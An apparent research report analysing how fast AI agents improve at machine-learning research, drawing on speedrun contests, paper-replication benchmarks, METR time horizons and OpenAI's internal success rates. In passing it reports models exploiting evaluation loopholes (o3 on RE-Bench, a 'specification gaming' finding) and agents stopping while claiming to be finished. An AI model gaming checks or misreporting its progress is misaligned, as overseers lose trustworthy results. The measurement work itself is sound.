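The speed-up grew 17-fold in 11 months, but the human time grew only 3.6-fold, doubling every six months. Later speed-ups are usually harder to find, so people would probably need longer than this to reach 52x, if they could reach it at all. In that case the human time grew faster, perhaps as fast as METR's software horizons or faster. METR estimates that Mythos Preview's software horizon is at least 16 hours, so the human time and the software horizon may also be similar in length. But this is one problem with a fixed goal and an automatic score, and agents tend to do best on this kind of work.

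### Why 52x and 1.5% can both be right

Much of the difference comes from the starting code. A 4x speed-up is equivalent to cutting the running time by 1% about 138 times in a row. Each 1% cut therefore takes a researcher two to three and a half minutes on Anthropic's task, compared with 16 hours on the NanoGPT speedrun, which is roughly 275 to 550 times as long.

The labour cost of each 1% improvement also rose during the speedrun. It was about $200 before record 19, when contestants were mostly bringing in known techniques, and has been about $2,500 since.

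The agents' results on the two tasks represent surprisingly similar amounts of human labour. At 16 hours per 1%, Opus 4.8's verified speedrun gain of 1.5% equals about 24 hours of work and GPT-5.5's 1% equals 16, close to the 11 to 23 hours estimated for a 52x speed-up on Anthropic's task. The speedrun times come from people who already knew the code. One contestant needed about 70 hours for his first record, mostly to learn the code and the rules, so a newcomer would probably take much longer than 24 hours to match Opus 4.8.

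The two tasks also use different human baselines. Anthropic compares Claude with one skilled researcher working for up to a day. On the speedrun, an agent has to improve on the combined work of 38 contestants, ten of whom contributed 90% of the total speed-up. An agent could be better than most individual researchers and still add little to code that already contains the contestants' best ideas.

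Small improvements are also expensive to verify. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single run's time and δ the true improvement. For the improvement to be twice the standard error of the measured difference, the old and new code each need about n runs, where:

n = 8σ²/δ²

If σ is 0.5%, detecting a 0.5% improvement takes eight runs of each version, while detecting a 0.1% improvement takes 200. A threefold speed-up is obvious from a single run. Agents working on highly optimised code therefore spend much more of their budget testing whether a change helped. The problem can be worse for the largest models, where METR says that accurately measuring the effect of a new training method may take millions of dollars of computing.

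### Newer models and a slower starting point

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were the newest models in METR's experiment. Prime Intellect, an AI company that rents out computing power, has since tested other models on a different track of the speedrun. This track counts training steps instead of seconds, and contestants may change little besides the optimizer and its settings.

In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) described two weeks of work by agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did about 10,000 training runs. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. By August someone had claimed 2,600 steps, which Prime Intellect treats as the human record.

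For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published that month, the company did 153 runs with 18 models. It cut off their internet access and started them from code that needs 3,290 steps. A model's score is the share of the gap to the human record that it closes:

share closed = (3,290 − steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

The leading models and two from METR's experiment compare as follows, using the results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*:

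| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 (best run) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

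The best results favour models that ran for longer, so the 24-hour column is a fairer comparison. Two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps after 24 hours. The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 could therefore be chance, but both were well ahead of Opus 4.8. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one, so these results are better than those of a typical run.

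How much an agent improves training again depends heavily on the starting point. Opus 4.8 cut the number of steps by 8% here, but cut training time by only 1.5% when it started from record 78. Part of the gap may arise because counting steps ignores any extra time that each step takes. Prime Intellect reports that agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress on NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the AI company Intology that gave them about 2.7 days without internet access.

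Most models in Prime Intellect's test found similar ideas, and no model invented a fundamentally new method. The better models differed mainly in how carefully they ran experiments. They repeated tests with borderline results, returned to failed ideas after other parts of the code had changed, and removed additions that no longer helped.

Fable 5 did bring a new idea to a related contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that the model beat the best earlier solution by starting with smaller images. This trick is absent from the contest's public history but common in work on larger image collections. Fable 5 found some form of it in four of its five runs.

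Agents have also lowered the main NanoGPT record since METR's experiment, which started from record 78. In a social media post in June, Wang (2026) reported that work by the AI company Recursive had cut it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. This 3% gain is twice what Opus 4.8 achieved, and at METR's rate people would need about 47 hours to match it. Calculating an expenditure horizon would also require knowing the cost of Recursive's agents and experiments.

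## Replicating and carrying out whole research papers

An agent that replicates a research paper starts with only the text, whereas a speedrun contestant starts with working code and has one number to improve. The agent has to write the code, run the experiments and get results that agree with the published ones. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 20 papers chosen for special presentation at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The OpenAI team says replicating one takes an expert at least several days.

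### How PaperBench grades a replication

The agent receives the paper and a list of clarifications from its authors. It may browse the web but may not look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication. It submits its own code with a script that is supposed to produce all the results. OpenAI runs the script on a fresh machine, which makes it hard to pass off typed-in numbers as experimental results.

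Each paper has a grading tree, which OpenAI's engineers drafted and one of the paper's authors checked. The trunk is the replication as a whole, the branches are its main contributions, and these divide until they reach requirements that a grader can mark as pass or fail. The 20 trees contain 8,316 such requirements, of three types:

- **Code:** the code appears to carry out a step correctly.
- **Execution:** the script actually ran the step.
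- **Result:** the output agrees with a finding in the paper.

Every item has a weight for its importance, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the items below it:

branch score = Σ(weight × score) / Σ(weight)

Agents don't see the grading tree. If a branch had a code requirement with weight 2 and a result requirement with weight 1, correct code that never produced the result would earn 67% for that branch.

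Grading one attempt by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so OpenAI has a language model, o3-mini, judge each requirement separately, at about $66 per attempt. OpenAI compared the judge with human graders on attempts at five papers, and the judge scored 0.83 on F1, an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect and random marking scored 0.49. The judge was most accurate on results (0.94) and least accurate on code (0.72), where agents earn most of their points.

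### Agents and PhDs over 48 hours

OpenAI recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers. Participants chose papers they felt confident about and could use AI assistants. After a week of part-time work, OpenAI continued only the best attempt on each paper. One of these attempts ended at 24 hours, leaving three papers for the full comparison.

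On those three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. The agent was ahead at first but hardly improved after its first hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours. In RE-Bench, people overtook agents at a little under eight hours. They may have needed longer on the three papers because they had to read a paper and build everything from scratch. A typical participant would probably have overtaken o1 even later, since OpenAI kept only the best of three attempts.

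Splitting the scores by type of requirement shows how little of the work anyone finished. The agents' figures cover all 20 papers and the people's only three:

| | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human attempts, 48 hours | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |
| o1, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), 12 hours | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

After 48 hours, even the best people had matched less than a tenth of the papers' results, so their 41.4% score is mostly credit for code. The agents' scripts ran for five and a half minutes on average, which is little time to train a model.

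### Scores from 2025 and 2026

In OpenAI's main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2%. Most models stopped early, claiming to have finished or to be stuck. OpenAI then removed the option to stop and prompted the models to work one step at a time. This raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%, so which model scored higher depended on the agent software.

Software also accounts for much of the best 2026 result in Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*. Their system, AiScientist, has one agent that hands out reading, planning, coding and experiments to specialist agents, which keep their notes and results in shared files. With GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, it scored 33.7% on all 20 papers. The table compares this with other results on the full set:

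| Model | Agent software | Time limit | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | OpenAI's basic agent | 12 hours | o3-mini | 21.0% |
| o1 | OpenAI's step-by-step agent | 12 hours | o3-mini | 24.4% |
| GLM-5 | OpenAI's step-by-step agent | 24 hours | GPT-5.4 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 24 hours | GPT-5.4 | 29.5% |
| GLM-5 | AiScientist | 24 hours | GPT-5.4 | 33.7% |

GLM-5 scored slightly lower than o1 had a year earlier, despite having the same agent software and twice the time. GLM-5 is probably not worse at this work, so GPT-5.4 may be a stricter judge than o3-mini. The graphics processor also changed. These scores therefore can't be used to measure how fast agents have improved at replication.

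We also can't tell from the new agents' scores whether agents have caught up with the PhDs. Chen and colleagues compare the best early agent's 21% with the PhDs' 41%, but the agent was scored on 20 papers and the PhDs on only three. A fair comparison would require the same judge to score the new agents on those three papers.

Some published scores come from PaperBench Code-Dev, an easier version that grades only the code requirements and never runs the script. o1 scored 43.4% on it, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark, and scores on the two versions are only weakly correlated. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a subset of Code-Dev and stopped two of its agents after an hour. A score above the original 21% on these versions could therefore reflect the easier test rather than progress.

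### Why partial credit is not a horizon

A horizon depends on how often an agent completes whole tasks of known length. Suppose one agent perfectly replicates six of the 20 papers and scores zero on the rest, while another earns 30% on every paper. Both average 30%, but the second agent completes no tasks. The weights don't help convert a score into a horizon, because they reflect a requirement's importance rather than the time a person needs to meet it.

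On benchmarks that report both measures, agents' partial-credit scores are much higher than their rates of full replication. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) covers 93 replication tasks from many scientific disciplines. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% in partial credit but passed the 90% threshold for full reproduction on only 13 tasks (14%). In *PRBench* (2026), a similar test in physics, the best agent scored 34% and no agent completed any task from start to finish.

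A simple model shows why. If a replication has n equally important parts, and an agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

- expected partial credit = p
- chance of completing everything = pⁿ

If a task has ten independent parts, raising the chance of success on each part from 60% to 90% raises partial credit by half, but it raises the chance of completing all ten from 0.6% to 35%. A modest gain in rubric score can therefore correspond to a large gain in task horizon.

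The 24-hour crossover between o1 and the PhDs isn't a horizon either, for the same reason as in RE-Bench. Deriving a horizon would require a pass mark for each paper, the time skilled people need to reach it, papers that differ widely in length, and repeated runs. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) supplies the pass marks. For each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, it set in advance one result to reproduce, the criterion for success, and a budget of processor hours. Four agents each tried every paper once.

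Success depended heavily on what the original authors had released. The last column below uses METR's average slope of 0.6 to convert each success rate into a horizon, as a share of the time a person would need:

| Released with the paper | Best agent's success rate | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% | 66% of the human time |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% | 32% |
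| No code | 15% | 13% |

The implied horizon depends on how long people take, and those times are missing. If people need 40 hours to reproduce a result without the original code, the implied horizon is about 5 hours. If they need 160 hours, it is nearly 22. METR's software horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, which lies between the two, so we can't tell from these success rates whether replication horizons are shorter or longer than software horizons. The slope used in these estimates is also taken from other kinds of tasks, and replication may have a different one.

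### Research questions without a known answer

In a replication task, an agent is told which experiments to run and what they should show. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, withheld both. They gave agents the central question of a paper that its authors had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, then asked those authors to review the agent's paper as they would any conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the question.

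The team did this with two papers. Personas examined whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. TabPFN examined how to detect, without knowing the right answers, that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had $3,000 to spend on the language model, a separate budget for GPUs, and full web access. The team extended the five-day time limit to six days because the agents, reviewing their own drafts, still rated them below acceptance. The team also fixed a bug in OpenClaw, the agent software, and asked for clearer rewrites.

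The authors rejected both papers. They gave Personas 2 out of 6 (reject) and TabPFN 1 out of 6 (strong reject), and criticised the writing in both as dense and hard to follow. Their main objections were to the research itself:

- **Personas:** The agent picked five traits, such as formal and cheerful, without a clear reason. It trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, which could make the method look successful almost by construction. It also conceded that changing the weights worked no better than an existing method of similar capacity.
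- **TabPFN:** The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". The detector it offered instead closely resembled published ones. It scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers, with no human help apart from the OpenClaw fix. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

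Both reviewers said that the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first approaches, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction again. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

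Each agent could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use them to train agents to produce it, and progress might be fast. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether their reviewer can, because it reviewed only bad papers and may reject everything.

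### How much two cases can show

To check whether the model or OpenClaw had caused the failures, the team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent tested its idea on real data that had changed over time, which the reviewer had wanted to see more of. Otherwise it failed in similar ways. Its experiments were too small to support a conclusion, and it made no new contribution. It also managed its budget badly, this time by spending too quickly, and used all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. The published author reviews cover only the Opus 4.8 papers, so this assessment of the GPT-5.6 Sol run is the team's own.

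Two rejections are weak evidence about the success rate, since an agent that succeeded on half of such questions would still fail both a quarter of the time. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had no worthwhile result. The team could not test Anthropic's Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

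An agent would usually fail even if it were exactly as good at research as at software. Suppose each question represents 500 hours of human work, a guess based on the months the authors spent. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the agent would succeed about 4% of the time. The rejections alone are therefore no evidence that horizons are shorter for research than for software.

The agents failed even though they had time and money left and their code ran. They were poor at judging which experiment would answer the question, when a negative result was strong enough to believe, and when to abandon a plan. More engineering skill would not have fixed these problems. The cases suggest that agents are further behind at deciding what an experiment should show than at building one that has already been specified. METR later tested this kind of judgement separately.

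Agents are also unreliable when the experiment is specified for them. In Salunkhe and colleagues' test, where the target was fixed, the best agent failed on 85% of papers without code. The agents on open questions had easier engineering in one respect, because they chose their own experiments and had no published number to match. An experiment that runs without errors can still be wrong. The agents' most common error in the replication test, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write out the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Knowing what to check also takes judgement, even when someone else has designed the experiment.

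## METR's 2026 tests of longer tasks and of tasks that need judgement

Kirgis and colleagues blamed poor judgement for the failure of their research agents, but studied only two questions. In METR's tests of November 2026, which also covered judgement, Kinniment and colleagues evaluated publicly available models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. The tests included TH2, a newer set of much longer tasks, and a few tasks whose results no program can check, such as designing an evaluation of AI systems. The longer tasks extend METR's software horizon, and the judgement tasks cover a part of research that the horizon mostly leaves out.

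### Why METR needed longer tasks

The longest tasks in TH1.1 take people about 30 hours. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would pass 56% of tasks of that length and 80% of eight-hour tasks. A still better agent would pass more of both, leaving METR only a handful of failures from which to estimate its horizon. In January, METR doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, which made its estimates for recent models significantly more precise.

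Small choices in the analysis also matter more once agents pass most of a suite. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models, so it also changed the estimated growth rate.

According to Newsroom America, the new tasks should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more of them are open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimated rather than measured.

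### A horizon of about a work week

Faisal, citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the slope is still 0.6, the 80% horizon is about eight hours.

Extrapolating from the older suite gives a similar length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam, describes a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which summarises a model's general ability in one score. Under this rule, METR's 80% horizon doubles with each gain of about five points. Naam uses extrapolated figures for OpenAI's models in late 2026 that come to roughly nine hours at 80% success, but he thinks such figures greatly overstate what agents can do in real research.

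The work week is a rounded figure, reported without an error range. In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis of METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. This modest increase covers only errors that partly cancel out across tasks. If the human times are all too long, or all too short, by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, a 40-hour horizon could be from 17 to 92 hours. The range may be wider for TH2, because people have completed few of its tasks.

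### A doubling time of 3.6 months

The length of tasks that the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, in Faisal's account of the updated chart. Newsroom America gives four months for the original chart. METR's first paper gave about seven, so four months fits its later estimates better. The new figure falls between METR's two recent estimates from TH1.1:

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
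|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber, 80% horizon, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 6-fold |
| METR, TH1.1, since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 7-fold |
| METR's updated chart, November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| METR, TH1.1, since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17-fold |

The update is good evidence that growth on this kind of task has not slowed much. It provides little evidence that growth has sped up, because changing the starting year alone shifts METR's doubling time by more than a month.

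Errors in the estimated human times affect the recent trend more than the whole trend. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to about 40 hours, which is 9.4 doublings in 42 months, or one every 4.5 months. If METR's times for the new tasks are twice the true times, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 20 hours and the doubling time becomes 5.0 months. The doubling time since Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, is 4.0 months, and the same error would raise it to 9.5 months. A forecast based on the last few months of growth therefore depends heavily on METR's guesses about how long people would take.

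The 3.6-month figure also comes from a suite that mixes machine learning with other software work, so it can't show whether time horizons are growing faster or slower in research engineering than in the rest. The research organisation Epoch AI separately looked for a recent acceleration in several measures of AI ability. It found an acceleration in three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, but not in WeirdML, the benchmark of machine-learning problems.

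This doesn't show that machine learning is falling behind, because models get no external tools on WeirdML and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on working without them. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. It warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check than programming and mathematics.

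### Faster progress at Anthropic, measured on checkable tasks

METR met the same limit in a separate study that month, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

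METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it called this share very uncertain.

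An index like this doesn't use human completion times, so errors in METR's estimates of task length don't affect it. If each doubling of the horizon takes a fixed number of index points, as in the rule of thumb for ECI, an index that rises 1.9 times as fast would shorten a four-month doubling time to about two months. The updated METR chart shows no such change, but it may combine several years and it covers other companies. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading models.

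METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The error could instead be an underestimate if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

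### Designing evaluations

Automatically scored tasks need answers that a program can read, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's statement that this tends to reduce the need for sensible value judgements. In METR's new judgement tasks, people score the answers instead of a program.

In one of them, models do a task from METR's own research, designing new AI evaluations, and METR researchers score the designs. A useful design has to measure something that matters, give different results for strong and weak models, and leave few loopholes of the kind that o3 exploited in RE-Bench.

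METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The same article reports that METR calls Claude Opus 5.5's level "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal also reports both findings, although the summary above his article says that no model cleared the bar. A model could clear the bar without designing a useful evaluation if the bar is lower than METR's standard for a design it would use.

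The improvement over the year is evidence of progress, but it can't be turned into a growth rate because "clearly below" and "borderline above" are ranks with no fixed distance between them. The success rate for useful designs was zero throughout, so that measure shows no progress.

A success rate of zero may also be unsurprising. Suppose that an agent with a 40-hour software horizon submits ten designs and that each succeeds or fails independently. The table shows how often all ten would fail if the agent were exactly as good at designing evaluations as at software:

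| Human time for one useful design | Predicted success rate | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 80% | Less than 0.001% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 0.1% |
| 200 hours | 20% | 11% |
| 1,000 hours | 6% | 55% |

Ten failures are strong evidence that the agent is worse at this work than at software if a person needs a day or a week to do it, but almost no evidence if a person needs several months. Designs by the same model also tend to share faults, so ten failures are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be.

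The success rate of human designers matters just as much. METR may also reject most proposals from people, because a new evaluation has to be worth the staff time it takes to build. If METR would use one human proposal in ten, a set of ten would contain none that METR would use 35% of the time. Without a human comparison, this task is better evidence that agents can't yet replace METR's researchers than that they do worse than a typical applicant for the job.

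### Scoring philosophical arguments

In the other judgement task, models scored philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they fell short of human performance. Philosophy is far from machine learning, but the task isolates the ability to tell a good argument from a bad one when no experiment or program can give the answer, which research also requires.

The task is also probably short. If judging an argument takes a person 20 minutes, a 40-hour software horizon predicts a 98% success rate. A model that does clearly worse than people on such a task is failing for reasons other than length. As with GPQA Diamond, a horizon for this task would mean little, because shorter arguments might not help the model.

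The size of the gap depends on what counts as a correct score. A programming test can show that an unusual solution works, but philosophy answers are usually scored against other people's opinions, so a model can lose marks for a defensible view that differs from theirs. People may share assumptions with the human judges that a model lacks. This could explain a small gap between models and people, but hardly a large one.

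### From weak judgement to a shorter research horizon

These results suggest that agents' horizons are shorter for research than for software, but they don't show by how much. That depends on how often a project needs judgement and how much of the project a bad decision ruins. A simple model makes the difference clear. Suppose that a project succeeds only if the engineering works and every important judgement is right, and that these are independent:

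P(project succeeds) = P(engineering works) × P(all judgements are right)

The first term follows METR's curve with a slope of 0.6. The second could take several forms. A project might depend on a single decision at the start, such as which idea to pursue, or it might need a new decision every day. The table gives the resulting research horizon for two agents, one with an engineering horizon of 40 hours and one with an engineering horizon ten times as long:

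| Judgements needed | Research horizon, 40-hour agent | Research horizon, 400-hour agent | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 hours | 400 hours | 10-fold |
| One, right 80% of the time | 22 hours | 222 hours | 10-fold |
| One, right 60% of the time | 6 hours | 62 hours | 10-fold |
| One every 8 hours, each right 90% of the time | 20 hours | 42 hours | 2-fold |

When a project depends on a single decision, weak judgement shortens the research horizon but doesn't change its growth rate, so the research horizon trails the engineering horizon by a constant amount of time. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the lag is about ten months for the agent that decides correctly 60% of the time. An agent that decides correctly less than half the time has no 50% horizon for such projects, however good its engineering.

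With a decision every eight hours, the growth rate falls too. At 3.6 months per doubling, the engineering horizon grows tenfold in a year, while the research horizon only doubles. Even perfect engineering could not raise the research horizon above 53 hours, because an agent that gets each decision right 90% of the time has a 50% chance of making them all correctly over that period. Better judgement would raise this limit quickly, to 108 hours for an agent that is right 95% of the time.

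The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied made bad decisions both at the start and later on. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents, too, still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

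The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because researchers can recover from bad decisions. An agent that notices after a day that its approach has failed loses only that day's work. But recovery takes judgement, because the agent has to recognise the failure. Having money for a second attempt is not enough, since the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' main experiment left much of theirs unspent.

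METR's judgement tasks are few and test judgement by itself, so they can't show which row of the table is closest to real research. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers who ran the tests, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study than checkable ones, and especially hard to quantify. He expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. According to Newsroom America, he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

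Companies can also work around weak judgement by leaving the decisions to people. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI contributes to research there mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. A researcher can choose the experiments, hand the engineering to an agent, and check the results. The engineering horizon then limits how much work the researcher can delegate at once, but even an agent with poor judgement can speed up the research.

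## Success rates on researchers' own tasks at OpenAI and Google

In September and November 2026, OpenAI used records of what its researchers asked agents to do, and what happened, to estimate how often agents succeed at tasks from its own research. Google published a similar chart between those dates. Nobody wrote these tasks as a test or picked them because a program could score them, so they are closer to everyday research engineering than benchmark tasks are, but it is less certain how long the tasks take humans and whether the agents succeeded.

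### How OpenAI judged real sessions

METR decides how long a task takes people, and what counts as a pass, before an agent starts. OpenAI had to work out both afterwards. The September report from OpenAI describes roughly this procedure:

1. Take tasks that members of the research organisation gave to coding agents. The organisation includes managers and people who build research infrastructure, and the data cover most of its agent use.
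2. Sort the tasks into bins by the estimated time a human would need.
3. Use an AI agent, which OpenAI calls an agentic classifier, to determine whether each task succeeded.
4. Leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and any point on the chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably favours tasks with a clear test of success, such as repairing a program that crashes. When an agent instead concludes that a training method isn't worth pursuing, researchers may never learn whether it was right.

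Classifier mistakes matter most where success is rare. If the classifier misjudged 5% of successes and 5% of failures, a true success rate of 9% would appear as 13%, while a true rate of 46% would hardly change. OpenAI says such measures are complex to develop and validate.

The September report also shows that over the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In November, OpenAI reported tasks that agents complete "on their own" and called the results autonomous success rates. This suggests that a task no longer counts as a success if someone had to step in, which is closer to METR's practice. The two sets of results can't be joined into one trend, because OpenAI updated the method and covered a longer period (March to October instead of January to July).

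The change in definition could have a large effect on the success rate. If more than half of successes on the longer tasks still need help, a 35% success rate without help would correspond to more than 70% when successes with help are also counted.

### The rise from March to October

The November report gives these success rates:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase in the odds of success |
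|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold |

Success rates vary widely by type of work. The table below combines OpenAI's examples with second-hand figures from TechRadar and the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories that were measured from August to October and may overlap with the narrower ones.

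| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for users) | 25% |

Most of the research engineering is in the lower half of the table. If serving code and monitoring tasks were equally long, their success rates of 25% and 79% would imply a 16-fold difference in horizon at METR's average slope of 0.6. But their lengths probably differ, since checking on a training run can take a person a few minutes, so the true difference in horizon could be much smaller.

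The low rate for inference and serving code is surprising, because agents do best at making code faster in RE-Bench and in Anthropic's speed-up test. Those tests give the agent a small program with a single score. Code that serves a company's models has to work with many other systems, which may be why agents do much worse on it.

The success rates are little evidence of how well the agents choose what to research. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output in the September data. When OpenAI asked its researchers about the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with every idea they named, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed some ideas in conversation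 with Codex.

### From two success rates to a horizon

OpenAI has not published a horizon in the text of its reports. The horizons in this table are original arithmetic on its four percentages, not OpenAI's figures:

| | March | October | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope (β) | 0.69 | 0.46 | — | — |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold | About 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | About 19 months |

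The calculation fits METR's logistic curve through two points. It assigns every task in a bin the same length, the bin's geometric midpoint (the square root of the product of the bin's two ends). The midpoints are 2.83 hours and 5.66 hours, one doubling apart, so the slope is the difference between the log-odds of success at those lengths.

In October the log-odds of success were −0.16 for 2.83-hour tasks and −0.62 for 5.66-hour tasks, so they fell by 0.46 when task length doubled. The 50% horizon is therefore 0.16/0.46 = 0.35 doublings below 2.83 hours, or 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon is another 1.39/0.46 = 3.0 doublings shorter, or 16 minutes.

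A flatter slope puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% horizon. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, but the 80% horizon hardly changed because the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon fell from a quarter to an eighth.

The slope flattened because agents improved more on the longer tasks. This would happen if agents got better at long tasks but kept failing for reasons that affect tasks of any length, such as an unclear request or a broken tool.

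The 80% horizon is unreliable because it is estimated from only four percentages. October's 50% horizon is close to the shorter bin, but its 80% horizon is more than three doublings below that bin. OpenAI also rounds its percentages, which alone could put the 80% horizon anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 13 to 21 minutes in October, so it may not have grown or may have more than doubled. The 50% horizon is more reliable, with a doubling time of 4.1 to 6.3 months.

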